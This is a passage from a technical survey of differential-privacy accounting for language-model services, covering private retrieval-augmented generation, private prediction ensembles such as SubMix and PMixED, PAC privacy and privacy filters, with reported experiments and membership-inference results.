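Charging only the documents that the model reads does not account for everything the answers reveal. Removing one document from the collection can move another into the top $k$, where the second document would use up budget and might then be missing from a later answer. That later answer would reveal something about the first document without any charge to it, as happened with Ann and Bob's incomes.

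The fixed threshold wastes budget when scores vary between questions. If $\tau$ is low enough to find documents for every question, some questions will have far more than $k$ documents above it, and the system will charge all of them. Wu and colleagues' second system, MURAG-ADA, chooses a new threshold for each question. It divides the range of scores into narrow bins and works down from the highest. In each bin, it counts the documents that still have budget and adds that count, plus random noise, to a running total. When the total reaches $k$, it stops and uses the bottom of that bin as the threshold.

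This threshold depends on other documents only through the noisy counts, which the system treats as published results, and Feldman and Zrnic's filter allows decisions based on earlier results. Each document falls into one bin, so it affects at most one count, and the system charges it $\varepsilon_{\text{thr}}$ for that. The system charges nothing to documents in bins that the search never reaches. Wu and colleagues point out that publishing a noisy version of the $k$-th highest score, a more obvious method, would charge every document for every query.

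The noise changed the thresholds only slightly. With $\varepsilon_{\text{thr}} = 1$, they were within 0.2 of the exact value on one set of questions, where most scores lay between 70 and 100.

### Tests with a few hundred questions

Wu and colleagues tested both systems with three fairly small language models, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. They used four sets of questions:

- 100 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches
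- 100 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- 400 from MQuAKE, in 100 chains of linked questions about the same people and things
- 100 from ChatDoctor, a set of patients' questions to doctors

The models consulted about 20 million Wikipedia documents for the first three sets and about 200,000 other patient-doctor exchanges for ChatDoctor. The main tests used $M = 1$, so the system retired each document after one charge.

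With a total $\varepsilon$ of 10, both systems beat the same model without documents in most cases. Protecting each answer separately and adding up the privacy losses required a total $\varepsilon$ of more than 1,000 for similar accuracy. Wu and colleagues also tried drawing a random sample of the collection for each query, which reduces the privacy loss per query as random batches do in DP-SGD. This did worse than using no documents. If 50 documents are relevant and the system samples a tenth of the collection, only about five of them are available for the vote.

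MURAG did better on the unrelated questions and MURAG-ADA on the linked ones. The difference shows in the share of retrieved documents that were truly among the 50 most relevant:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MQuAKE (linked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MURAG | 78.8% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| MURAG-ADA | 92.6% | 94.6% | 40.7% |
| Exact threshold, without privacy | 99.4% | 99.6% | 43.5% |

Even an exact threshold reached only 43.5% on the linked questions. The main problem was probably retirement, because earlier questions in a chain had used up the documents that later ones needed.

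Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Only Pay What You Must Spend*, tested MURAG again as a competitor to their own system, SparsePay-RAG, and added a newer model. These are the percentages of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly, with $\varepsilon = 10$ for the two private systems:

| Model | No documents | MURAG | SparsePay-RAG | Documents without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
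| OPT-1.3B | 31 | 39 | 51 | 60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26 | 29 | 42 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 78 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 78 | 85 | 85 |

MURAG helped the two smallest models but not the two larger ones, and the pattern on TriviaQA was similar. With only 100 questions, differences of one or two points could be chance. Wikipedia is also a poor substitute for a private collection. The models had almost certainly trained on it, so the larger ones could already answer most of the questions without retrieval, and the assumption behind the privacy guarantee didn't hold.

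Wu and colleagues also attacked the ChatDoctor system. For each target document, the attacker asked 30 questions that someone with the document could answer and guessed that the document was in the collection if the system answered many of them correctly. They scored the attack by its AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC was about 0.6 without protection and about 0.5 with either private system at $\varepsilon = 10$.

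This is evidence about only one attack on one collection, and $\varepsilon = 10$ would in principle permit a far more accurate attack. In the survey *From One Query to Many*, Zhang, who also worked on MURAG, points out that the documents inside and outside the collection came from different sources, so an attack might tell them apart by their content alone. MURAG does have the advantage that its $\varepsilon$ covers all 30 questions. If a system protects each answer separately, its total $\varepsilon$ after 30 questions could be 30 times the reported figure.

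### The most useful documents run out first

Zhang uses a simple model to show how quickly documents disappear. Suppose each query independently has a probability $p$ of charging a certain document. With $M = 1$, the probability that the document is still available for query number $t$ is

$$(1 - p)^{t-1}.$$

A document's half-life is about 70 queries if it is relevant to 1% of them, fewer than three if it is relevant to 25%, and infinite if it is never relevant.

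Raising $M$ to 5 extends these half-lives to about 470 and 18 queries. Wu and colleagues found that this made both retrieval and answers more accurate, but it also made the total $\varepsilon$ five times as large. To keep the total at 10, the system would have to produce each answer with $\varepsilon_q = 2$, which is very small for the voting method. A method that needs a smaller $\varepsilon_q$ might make this practical. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2026) proposes DP-KSA, which writes a draft answer from each retrieved document, privately selects the words that appear most often in the drafts, and writes the final answer from those words alone. According to Zhang, it starts to beat a model without documents at an $\varepsilon_q$ of about 2, while DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needs 10 or more. But MURAG's proof requires $\delta = 0$ and DP-KSA has a positive $\delta$,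 so someone would have to extend the proof first.

The effect of retiring documents depends on how much the queries overlap. Most documents were relevant to only one or two of the 100 questions from Natural Questions or TriviaQA, so retirement had little effect. It could matter more in a hospital, where staff might ask many questions about the same few conditions. If someone asks the same question twice with $M = 1$, every document that passed the threshold the first time is unavailable the second time. A hostile user could therefore ask about a topic once to remove its documents for everyone else.

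Average accuracy can hide this decline because it mixes answers from before and after the best documents disappeared. Zhang recommends plotting accuracy against a question's position in the sequence.

Wu and colleagues suggest adding old answers to the collection as new documents. This uses no extra budget, because the answers are already private and reusing them is post-processing. It would deal with repeated questions, but an old answer contains little that could help with a different question about the same documents.

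SparsePay-RAG charges whole topics instead of documents. It uses a public model to generate a list of topics, such as medical conditions, and assigns each document to the closest one. Each query goes to the topics that best match it, and the system retires a topic after five uses. To save budget, it consults the documents only for tokens that the public model can't predict confidently. But a document can lose budget because of questions about other documents in its topic. In the ChatDoctor test, Sun and colleagues sorted about 115,000 documents into 1,000 topics and searched at least 2,000 documents per question. If topics are of average size, each question uses about 17 of them, so five uses per topic would last for only about 290 questions, even if users spread their questions evenly across topics.

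### Why the system can't show its sources

Many retrieval systems list the documents behind an answer so that readers can check it. DP conflicts with this practice because a system that satisfies it can display any given document with a probability of at most $\delta$. Zhang adds that choosing at random which real documents to show doesn't help, because the same limit applies to each one. MURAG has $\delta = 0$, so it can never show a real document.

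A larger budget can't solve this, because the privacy loss from displaying a document is infinite. MURAG's ledger lists the documents it charged for each answer, which is close to a list of sources, but the operator has to keep that list secret. It would also work poorly as citations, because it includes documents that the model never read.

Anyone who wants to credit sources must therefore accept a weaker privacy guarantee or less specific credit. Zhang mentions sanitised citations, which contain no identifiable text from the documents, but says they would need their own privacy analysis. SparsePay-RAG could probably name the topics it consulted without additional privacy loss, because it chooses them using only the query, the public list of topics, noisy counts of the documents in each topic, and a record of earlier uses. Readers would learn what kind of document the answer drew on, but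 couldn't check the answer against a particular one.

### Paying once for a synthetic collection

An operator can avoid charging documents for each query by creating a private synthetic version of the collection in advance. The model then uses only the synthetic documents to answer questions. Because post-processing a private output adds no privacy loss, the total loss stays the same however many questions users ask, as it does for a model trained with DP.

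| Approach | Total $\varepsilon$ after $T$ queries | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect each answer separately | up to $T \cdot \varepsilon_q$ | Privacy weakens with every answer |
| MURAG | at most $M \cdot \varepsilon_q$ | Useful documents disappear |
| Synthetic collection | fixed at $\varepsilon_0$ | Detail is lost before the first question |

Wu and colleagues tried this with an existing method called Private Evolution, which asks a language model for sample texts and then adjusts them to resemble the private collection. In many cases it did worse than using no documents, even at $\varepsilon = 200$. In one test, raising $\varepsilon$ from 10 to 200 made the synthetic texts resemble the collection more closely overall but made the answers less accurate, so matching a collection's general style doesn't preserve its facts.

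*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces DP-SynRAG, which is designed to keep more of the facts. A language model picks ten keywords from each document, and the system adds noise to the count of each keyword across the collection. Each of the most common keywords then defines a group, and a document can join up to five groups whose keywords it contains. Given the noisy counts, a document's groups depend only on its own text, which keeps the privacy loss low for the same reason as MURAG's fixed threshold. The system removes outliers from each group, has a model rephrase each remaining document, and combines the results token by token into one synthetic text per group.

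Mori and colleagues compared this with DP-RAG, which protects each answer separately. One of their tests, Medical Synth, uses 100 invented diseases, so a model can't know the answers from its training. The percentages of correct answers with Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Test | Questions | No documents | DP-SynRAG, total $\varepsilon = 10$ | DP-RAG, $\varepsilon = 10$ per answer | Documents without privacy |
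|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Synth (naming a disease) | 1,000 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 48.9 | 86.2 |
| Movielens (recommending a film) | 500 | 43.6 | 54.1 | 56.8 | 70.8 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 102 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 84.9 | 95.1 |

DP-RAG's total $\varepsilon$ in these tests was between about 1,000 and 10,000. When Mori and colleagues limited its total to 20, it failed completely by the twentieth question. DPSparseVoteRAG beat the synthetic collection on SearchQA, with 94.5%, but it used $\varepsilon = 10$ for every answer. Nobody seems to have compared DP-SynRAG directly with MURAG.

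The reported guarantee for DP-SynRAG uses $\delta = 0.001$, which is high for the 8,000 records in Medical Synth. A system that published each record in full with probability 0.001 would meet this guarantee and expose about eight records on average. But the Rényi bound behind the guarantee rules out such a system. Converted with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 13.

Names did leak less often with the synthetic records. Mori and colleagues asked Llama for the name of a patient with each of the 100 diseases. Real patients' full names appeared 81 times with the original records and once, on average, with the synthetic ones.

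Synthetic collections lose rare information. With another model, Phi-4-mini, DP-SynRAG named the right disease 79% of the time when more than 150 records mentioned it, but less than 1% of the time when 30 or fewer did. DP-RAG also failed on rare diseases. Mori and colleagues argue that this is inherent to private retrieval, because a system that reliably answered questions about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the collection had it. Limiting influence has the same effect, because if a single document can barely change any answer, the system can't pass on what only that document contains.

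A synthetic collection also goes out of date. Building one from the 8,000 medical records took about 40 minutes on one GPU, and Mori and colleagues suggest that the operator could regenerate only the groups that new documents join. But regenerating a group reads its old documents again, so it isn't post-processing, and those documents' privacy loss grows with each update. Feldman and Zrnic's filter could track this loss and leave out documents that had reached their limit, though Mori and colleagues don't propose this. The filter would then exclude documents based on how often their groups change, rather than how often users ask about them.

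## Can each answer be charged to the training data when the data are in the weights?

Data in a model's weights can affect every answer, so a provider can't set their charge to zero, as a retrieval system can for documents it didn't give the model. But charging each example separately would require retraining the model once for every example. It takes less computation to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. The provider can then calculate exactly how removing a part would have changed an answer by leaving out that part's model.

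### Hiding the model and protecting its answers

Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, set out a general approach called private prediction for services that keep a model hidden and let people query it. They point out that hiding the model isn't enough, because attackers had already worked out who was in the training data of models on Amazon's and Google's services from the answers alone. Their definition therefore requires the whole sequence of questions and answers to be $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private with respect to the training set, no matter how someone chooses each question after reading the earlier answers.

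Hiding the model can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose we want to learn a cut-off among $N$ possible values, such as the age at which people qualify for a discount. Publishing a cut-off under DP with $\delta = 0$ takes a number of examples that grows with $\log N$. Dwork and Feldman give a method for answering one question about which side of the cut-off an age falls on, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on $N$. As *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) notes, they concentrated on single questions, so answering a series of questions still requires composition.

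The baseline method splits the data into disjoint parts, trains an ordinary model on each and takes a private vote among the models. Each record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, no matter how much it changes that part's model. However, each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

A vote works well when there are only a few labels to choose from, but badly for language models, which choose each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Adding noise to every token's score can hide the real differences between scores. Language models already sample each token at random, and several systems use this randomness instead of adding noise.

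### SubMix: a budget for each part

Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *Submix*, start with a public language model and fine-tune copies of it on private text. All of a user's text goes into the same part. SubMix divides each part into halves and fine-tunes one copy on each half. It then produces each token as follows:

1. For each part, compare the predictions of its two halves. If they differ a lot, one of them may have memorised something, so this part calls for more weight on the public model.
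2. Average these weights over the parts, and mix the private models' predictions with the public model's accordingly.
3. For each part, calculate the Rényi divergence between this mixture and the one that the system would have used without the part. Deduct it from the part's own budget.
4. If every part still has budget, draw a token from the mixture. Otherwise, stop using the private models for good and answer from the public model.

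This is close to the individual filter, except that it charges parts of the data instead of people, and Ginart and colleagues prove their guarantee with Feldman and Zrnic's theorem. But the individual filter leaves out only the records that have run out of budget, while SubMix stops using all the private data as soon as one part runs out. The charges are also per-instance losses, so a part's charge depends on what the other parts contain, as Bob's charge did in the income example. Observing when SubMix stops therefore reveals something about those other parts. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge this leak, consider it small and describe a way to bound it.

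The SubMix experiments used GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and treated each block of 512 tokens as a user. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The public model scored 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 tokens with a Rényi loss of 2 at order 2. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this loss converts to $\varepsilon = 13.5$, a weak guarantee. Two methods that add noise to the combined predictions did no better than the public model, even for a single token.

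In another test, each user's text contained a secret number, and an attacker tried to make the system reveal it. SubMix prevented this even with a Rényi loss of 100. A loss that large guarantees almost no privacy, so in this test the mixing rule protected the numbers far better than it was guaranteed to.

### PMixED: a fixed charge for each token

SubMix can compute a token's privacy loss only after comparing its models' predictions. PMixED, introduced in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), is designed to fix that loss in advance. It mixes each private model's prediction with the public model's until the mixture is within a set Rényi divergence of the public prediction. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token from the result. Like clipping in DP-SGD, the limit applies whatever the training data contain.

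The provider chooses the total budget and the number of tokens beforehand, then divides the budget equally among the tokens. More tokens mean a smaller share for each, which pushes the answers closer to the public model's.

The published proof of the charge has a gap. It relies on an inequality that needs the divergence limit to hold at every order $\alpha$, but PMixED enforces it at only one. Suppose there are 100 private models and the limit is 0.02 at order 2. The public model gives some token a probability of one in a million. One private model raises this to 141 in a million, and the other 99 lower it to one in 20 billion. All 100 are within the limit, so PMixED leaves their predictions unchanged. The published formula gives a charge of 0.0008, but removing the model that raised the probability causes a divergence of 0.039. Such extreme disagreement may be rare, but a guarantee for every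 dataset has to cover it.

### AdaPMixED: charging what actually changed

Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed charge with a direct calculation, which also avoids this gap. Let $p$ be the average of all $N$ predictions after mixing with the public model, and let $p_{-i}$ be the average without model $i$. The charge for a token is

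$$\max_i D_\alpha^{\leftrightarrow}(p \,\|\, p_{-i}).$$

The provider can compute $p_{-i}$ without retraining anything, because no other model has seen part $i$.

Suppose there are four models and the next token is "yes" or "no". Three models give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and the fourth gives it 0.7, so the mixture gives it 0.55. Without the fourth model, this would be 0.5. At order 2, the larger of the two divergences is

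$$\log\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.55} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.45}\right) = 0.0101.$$

Removing one of the other models would move the mixture from 0.55 to 0.567, a divergence of 0.0011. AdaPMixED adds the larger divergence, 0.0101, to a single total for the whole dataset. SubMix would add each part's divergence to a separate total for that part. A provider could keep separate totals with AdaPMixED too, because AdaPMixED already calculates every divergence before taking the largest.

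The charge falls quickly as the number of models grows. If 99 models give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and one gives it 0.7, removing the outlier moves the mixture's probability from 0.502 to 0.5, and the charge is 0.000016. If all the models agree, the charge is zero.

Flemings and colleagues tested AdaPMixED with 80 to 100 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. These are the results for 99,840 tokens, at $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

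| Dataset | AdaPMixED's total $\varepsilon$ | Improvement in perplexity over DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 5.248 | 2.5 |
| One Billion Word (mostly news) | 3.186 | 5.0 |

With this many tokens, PMixED's answers were no better than the public model's. In a shorter test of 9,728 tokens, directly calculating the charges reduced the total $\varepsilon$ from 4.4 to 0.96 and improved the predictions.

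AdaPMixED also has a noisy check that adds little privacy loss and sends a query to the public model if the private models strongly disagree with it. The check seems to detect little, because in the main settings the private models can shift each probability in it by at most 0.0001, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the shorter test, the check sent 10.5% of tokens to the public model and cut the Rényi loss by about 7%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen tokens to the public model would probably have cut the loss more.

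The reported $\varepsilon$ doesn't mean the same thing as DP-SGD's, because it depends on the private data. Like other per-instance totals, it may itself reveal private information, as *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) notes. According to Flemings and colleagues, even checking it against a budget leaks information, so AdaPMixED can't enforce a limit and still meet Dwork and Feldman's definition. The total also depends on which tokens the system produces, so nobody can guarantee it in advance.

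### A part is not a document

WikiText-103 contains about 103 million tokens, so with 100 models, each part holds about a million tokens. A charge to a part doesn't show which of its documents affected the answer, or whether one mattered more than the rest.

The charge to a part may not even limit the effect of a single document in it. The charge is based on leaving out the part's model, but removing a document replaces that model with one trained on the rest of the part. Suppose four models all give "yes" a probability of 0.5, but the fourth would give it 0.9 if a certain document were missing from its training data. The charge to every part is zero because leaving out any one model changes nothing, yet without the document, the mixture's probability of "yes" would have been 0.6.

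A limit that holds whatever a part contains also covers each document in that part. Replacing the fourth model with the retrained one takes two changes, a removal and an addition. The limit applies to each change separately, so the bound for a document is looser than the bound for a part. PMixED is designed to give this kind of limit, while SubMix and AdaPMixED calculate charges only for the models the provider trained.

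Splitting the training data into more parts makes each charge more specific but leaves each model with less to learn from. With one document per part, the ledger would be as detailed as Feldman and Zrnic's, but the provider would need a separate model for every document.

### PAC privacy: limiting what an attacker can learn

Zhu and colleagues drop the requirement of disjoint parts. Their system secretly picks one training set from a list of 128 and uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy, which limits how often an attacker can correctly guess something about the training data. The limit assumes that the data came from a stated distribution, which here means that each of the 128 sets was equally likely to be picked.

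Zhu and colleagues build the list of sets by putting each example from a pool into exactly 64 randomly chosen sets. Someone who knows the whole list but not which set the system picked therefore has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether that set contains a given example.

For each question, the 128 models trained on these sets vote for an answer. The system then adds noise to the vote of the secretly chosen model. The amount of noise depends on how much the models disagree, with each model weighted by the updated probability of its set. If every model agrees, the system adds no noise. Otherwise, it adds enough that the answer reveals at most $b$ units of information about which set the system picked.

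After $T$ questions, the answers have revealed at most $bT$. When this total is small, an attacker guesses whether an example was in the chosen set correctly at most about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

of the time. With $b = 2^{-32}$, this is 51.08% after a million questions. It would take about 477 million to reach 73.1%, the limit that DP gives at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

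The accuracy of the answers depends on how often the models agree:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | IMDb (positive or negative review) | AG News (4 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the whole pool | 97.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 91.6 |
| One set from the list, no noise | 95.8 | 77.8 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| With noise, $b = 2^{-32}$ | 87.8 | 56.1 | 69.1 | 79.3 |

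Reducing $b$ from $2^{-16}$ to $2^{-32}$ hardly changed these results, because noise already determines almost every contested answer at $2^{-16}$ and unanimous answers need no noise at any budget. By contrast, the accuracy of a noisy vote among models trained on disjoint parts of the data, using DP to set the same limit on attackers, fell to that of random guessing as the number of questions grew.

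Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew all 128 sets and made the best possible guess from the answers. With $b = 2^{-32}$, this attacker was right 49.85% of the time after a million questions, which is no better than chance. With $b = 2^{-16}$, the attacker was right 64.9% of the time, although the formal limit had reached 100%. The questions came from the training images, so an attacker who searched for the most revealing questions might do better.

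The attacker's calculation could also provide a rough privacy account for each example. The current probabilities of the 64 sets that contain an example add up to the probability that the system used it. This probability starts at 50%, and its distance from 50% measures how much the answers have revealed about the example. Zhu and colleagues use the probability only to simulate attacks.

### Extending PAC privacy to text

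In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani extended this method to text generation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of 128 overlapping sets drawn from 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 invented test records. For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and each private model votes for one of them. The budget $b$ now applies to each token rather than each question.

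If each model drew its token separately, the models would often disagree by chance, and the system would add noise unnecessarily. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore give every model the same random numbers. Each model still samples from its own distribution, but models with similar predictions usually pick the same token.

When every model voted for its most likely token, all 128 agreed at 83.4% of positions. The public model predicted the next token correctly 38.2% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on all the articles did so 43.9% of the time. The private system with $b = 2^{-32}$ reached 42.4%, so it kept about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning. The limit on attackers is again 51.08%, now after a million tokens.

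The system charges $b$ for every token, even when the models agree and the token reveals nothing. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimated the actual leakage by measuring how much an ideal observer's uncertainty fell, and found it was about 17% of the total charge. Charging only for disagreement might save most of the budget, but they haven't proved that this would be safe.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their system with PMixED at the same 73.1% limit on attackers. They measured how much of each method's own improvement over the public model survived the privacy protection. Their system kept 98% at every length from 100 to a million tokens, while PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. The small dataset put PMixED at a disadvantage because PMixED has to split the articles into disjoint parts. The comparison used at most 32 parts, while PMixED's designers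 used 80. It did not include AdaPMixED.

### What PAC privacy gives up

PAC privacy adds noise only where training sets from the list lead to different answers, so it works with any model and doesn't need a worst-case bound. But unlike DP, it doesn't give a guarantee that holds for every dataset.

The limit on attackers also implies a rough limit on influence. If nobody can guess correctly more than 51.08% of the time, then the probability of any set of conversations differs by at most 2.2 percentage points between the 64 training sets with an example and the 64 without it. The two groups of training sets also differ in other ways, so this difference isn't quite the effect of the example.

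The limit is also an average, so a total of $bT = 0.00023$ would permit a system that reveals its whole training set in about one deployment in 21,000 and nothing in the rest.

A more serious problem for limiting influence is that the guarantee treats the pool of examples as fixed. It hides whether the chosen set contains an example but doesn't limit the effect of having that example in the pool. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested an extreme case by forcing the 64 models whose sets contained a test record to vote for its text. Without noise, an observer could tell almost perfectly whether the chosen set contained the record. With $b = 2^{-16}$, the system produced the text about half the time in either case, so seeing the text didn't help the observer determine whether the chosen set contained the record.

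Without the record in the pool, no model would have voted for its text and the system couldn't have produced it. Adding the record therefore raised the probability of that text from zero to about 50%, even though the accounting showed almost no leakage. DP with a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ rules out such a change.

### Obstacles at frontier scale

All of these systems need many models. Ginart and colleagues estimate that SubMix multiplies computation and storage by about eight. AdaPMixED uses 80 to 100 copies of a model and the PAC text system uses 128, but both save memory by storing only a small set of fine-tuned weights for each copy on top of a shared public model. By processing all 128 copies together, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made their system only five times slower than a single model, though they used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

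Sharing a public model also leaves that model's training data out of the accounting. The language-model systems account only for the fine-tuning text, but most of a frontier model's data are used in its initial training. To account for those data by part, a provider would have to train every model from scratch on a fraction of the text. With 100 equal, disjoint parts, each model would learn from 1% of it.

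The guarantees cover only the answers, so the weights must stay hidden. Unlike DP-SGD's guarantee, they can't apply to a model that anyone can download, and they no longer hold if someone steals the weights.

The budget also runs out. AdaPMixED's test produced 99,840 tokens, which a service that generates a billion tokens a day would produce in about nine seconds. At that rate, the PAC text system with $b = 2^{-32}$ would take about 11 hours to reach the same limit on attackers as DP with $\varepsilon = 1$. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* requires one $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to cover any number of queries, a stricter definition that none of these language-model systems meets.

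Zhu and colleagues get around the limit by using the private answers to train another model. Their system labelled 210,000 public images, and they kept the roughly 84,000 labels that the noise was least likely to have made wrong. A new model trained on these reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the private answers. The new model's answers are post-processing of the labels, so the provider charges the private data for the labels but not for the answers that users see.

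## Can the running total follow what the model actually said?

In an earlier example, a document raised the chance of a "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, and each query added 0.0408 to the document's total at order 2. That charge is the same whichever answer the model gives. The *realised* privacy loss, meaning the loss of the answer that actually came out, is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for a "yes" and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 for a "no". After 100 queries, the two ways of counting can be far apart:

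| "Yes" answers out of 100 | Total of the charges | Realised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.08 | −2.04 |
| 55 | 4.08 | −0.01 |
| 60 | 4.08 | 2.01 |
| 70 | 4.08 | 6.07 |

A conversation with 55 "yes" answers gives almost no evidence about whether the document was in the training set, even though the document changed the odds of every answer. The realised loss therefore measures the evidence that the document was present, not how much it changed those odds.

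Most filters deduct privacy budget based on what an answer could have revealed. Feldman and Zrnic's filter does this, and so does AdaPMixED, whose deduction for each token accounts for every token it might have drawn. The two ways to waste less budget are to describe each query's risk more exactly and to base the deduction on the actual answers.

### Gaussian accounting

Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) describes a query's risk with a single number, $\mu$. A query is $\mu$-GDP if no record's influence exceeds $\mu$ on the bell-curve scale that Panda and colleagues use. For a noisy sum to which a record contributes $q$, $\mu = q/\sigma$. Several queries combine as

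$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots + \mu_k^2}.$$

Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2023), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that this works under full adaptivity. If the squares add up to at most $B^2$ on every sequence of outputs that can occur, the whole sequence is $B$-GDP. In their proof, they suppose that the analyst uses all the remaining budget on one last noisy sum. Replacing part of that hypothetical sum with the next real query never makes the record easier to detect. At the start, the hypothetical sum uses the whole budget, so the finished sequence can't reveal more about the record than that single sum would.

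Koskela and colleagues' individual filter works like Feldman and Zrnic's, but counts $\mu^2$ for each record against a budget of $B^2$. For noisy sums, the equivalent Rényi quantity is $\alpha\mu^2/2$, so both filters can drop the same records at the same times. Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) helps because it converts to $\varepsilon$ without loss. A record that contributes 1 to each of a hundred sums with noise $\sigma = 10$ has a total $\mu$ of 1. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this gives $\varepsilon = 4.9$, versus 5.8 from the Rényi conversion. In a setting based on Feldman and Zrnic's training experiment, Koskela and colleagues could run 495 steps instead of 420 for the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.8.

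Choosing batches at random does not lower the GDP parameter $\mu$. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* notes that if a record contributes 1 to a noisy sum with probability $p$, the smallest valid $\mu$ is still $1/\sigma$, however small $p$ is. This is because a single $\mu$ has to cover the rare outputs that reveal the most, and those are almost as revealing as if the record had always been included.

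### Why exact accounting can fail

Tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss captures the benefit of random batches. It also suggests an obvious filter, the *natural filter*. Before each query, this filter combines the privacy loss distributions of all the queries so far with that of the next one. It allows the query if the combination reveals no more than the budget permits, whatever rate of false accusations an attacker accepts.

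This filter checks each path separately, and an analyst can exploit that. Suppose she wants to guess whether Ann is in a dataset and starts with even odds. Her first query gives no information half the time, and otherwise gives a hint that is right 80% of the time. She can then choose query A, which reveals the truth with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, or query B, which always gives a hint that is right 70% of the time. Her chances of guessing correctly are:

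| Result of the first query | Then A | Then B |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 65% | 70% |
| An 80% hint | 86% | 80% |
| Average | 75.5% | 75% |

Query B is useless after an 80% hint because B's weaker hint can't overturn it. The smallest budget that covers both paths limits her to being right 75.5% of the time, and the filter then allows either query. But if she chooses B when she has no information and A when she has a hint, she is right 78% of the time, which exceeds the limit.

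Her strategy works because neither A nor B is more revealing for every purpose. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* proves that the natural filter is safe for every budget only if all the allowed queries, and all combinations of them, can be ranked from least to most revealing. The theorem excludes some degenerate queries that nobody uses in practice. Gaussian queries meet this condition because a larger $\mu$ is always more revealing and any combination of them is also Gaussian. Single queries with $\delta = 0$ can be ranked by $\varepsilon$, but their combinations can't, so the filter is safe for two such queries but can fail with three. Choosing a Gaussian budget, or one stated as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, doesn't solve the problem.

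Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, independently found that the natural filter fails, even for the noisy sums over random batches that DP-SGD uses. The exact methods behind VaultGemma's guarantee therefore can't be used directly if the trainer adjusts the noise or batch size in response to earlier results. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* reports an error in their proof of a similar ranking condition, which a stronger assumption would fix. Tran and colleagues also built an approximate Gaussian filter for random batches, but it underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

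There is a limit to how badly the natural filter can fail. For up to $k$ queries that are equally revealing in both directions, a budget of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ still guarantees $(\chi(\varepsilon+1), \chi\delta)$-DP, where $\chi$ grows in proportion to

$$\left(\log k + \log(1 + 1/\varepsilon)\right)\log(1/\delta).$$

This is reassuring in theory but too loose to use. For 1,000 queries with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the expression is about 105. The theorem includes an unspecified constant factor, and if it were 1, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ would be about 210. Nobody knows whether the true privacy loss can get close to that.

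### Counting what is left

The same paper proposes a safe alternative, the *residue filter*, which stores the remaining budget instead of the loss so far. After each query, it chooses a new budget small enough that the query and the new budget together fit within the old one. Whatever the analyst does next can use up only the new budget, so the original budget holds for every strategy. In the example with Ann, the filter would have to set a budget after the first query that doesn't depend on whether she picks A or B. The existing filters for Rényi losses, for GDP and for $\delta = 0$ work essentially this way.

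The paper's new residue filter keeps the remaining budget Gaussian but uses each query's exact loss distribution. The ordinary GDP filter rounds a query up to the nearest Gaussian before subtracting it. For a query with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, this uses 0.0157 of the squared budget. The residue filter finds the largest Gaussian budget that fits alongside the query, and uses only about 0.01 if plenty of budget remains. When queries are small and the budget is large, it allows about $\pi/2$ times as many queries on average, or 57% more. That is asymptotically as many as if the analyst had fixed all the losses in advance.

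The paper analyses one total for everybody. As with Lécuyer's odometer, a version for each record seems possible but still needs a proof.

### The plan, the queries and the answers

All these filters ignore the answers when they set a charge, except that earlier answers may influence which query comes next. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, distinguish three levels of information that a filter can use:

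- the plan, which specifies how the system will respond to any possible history
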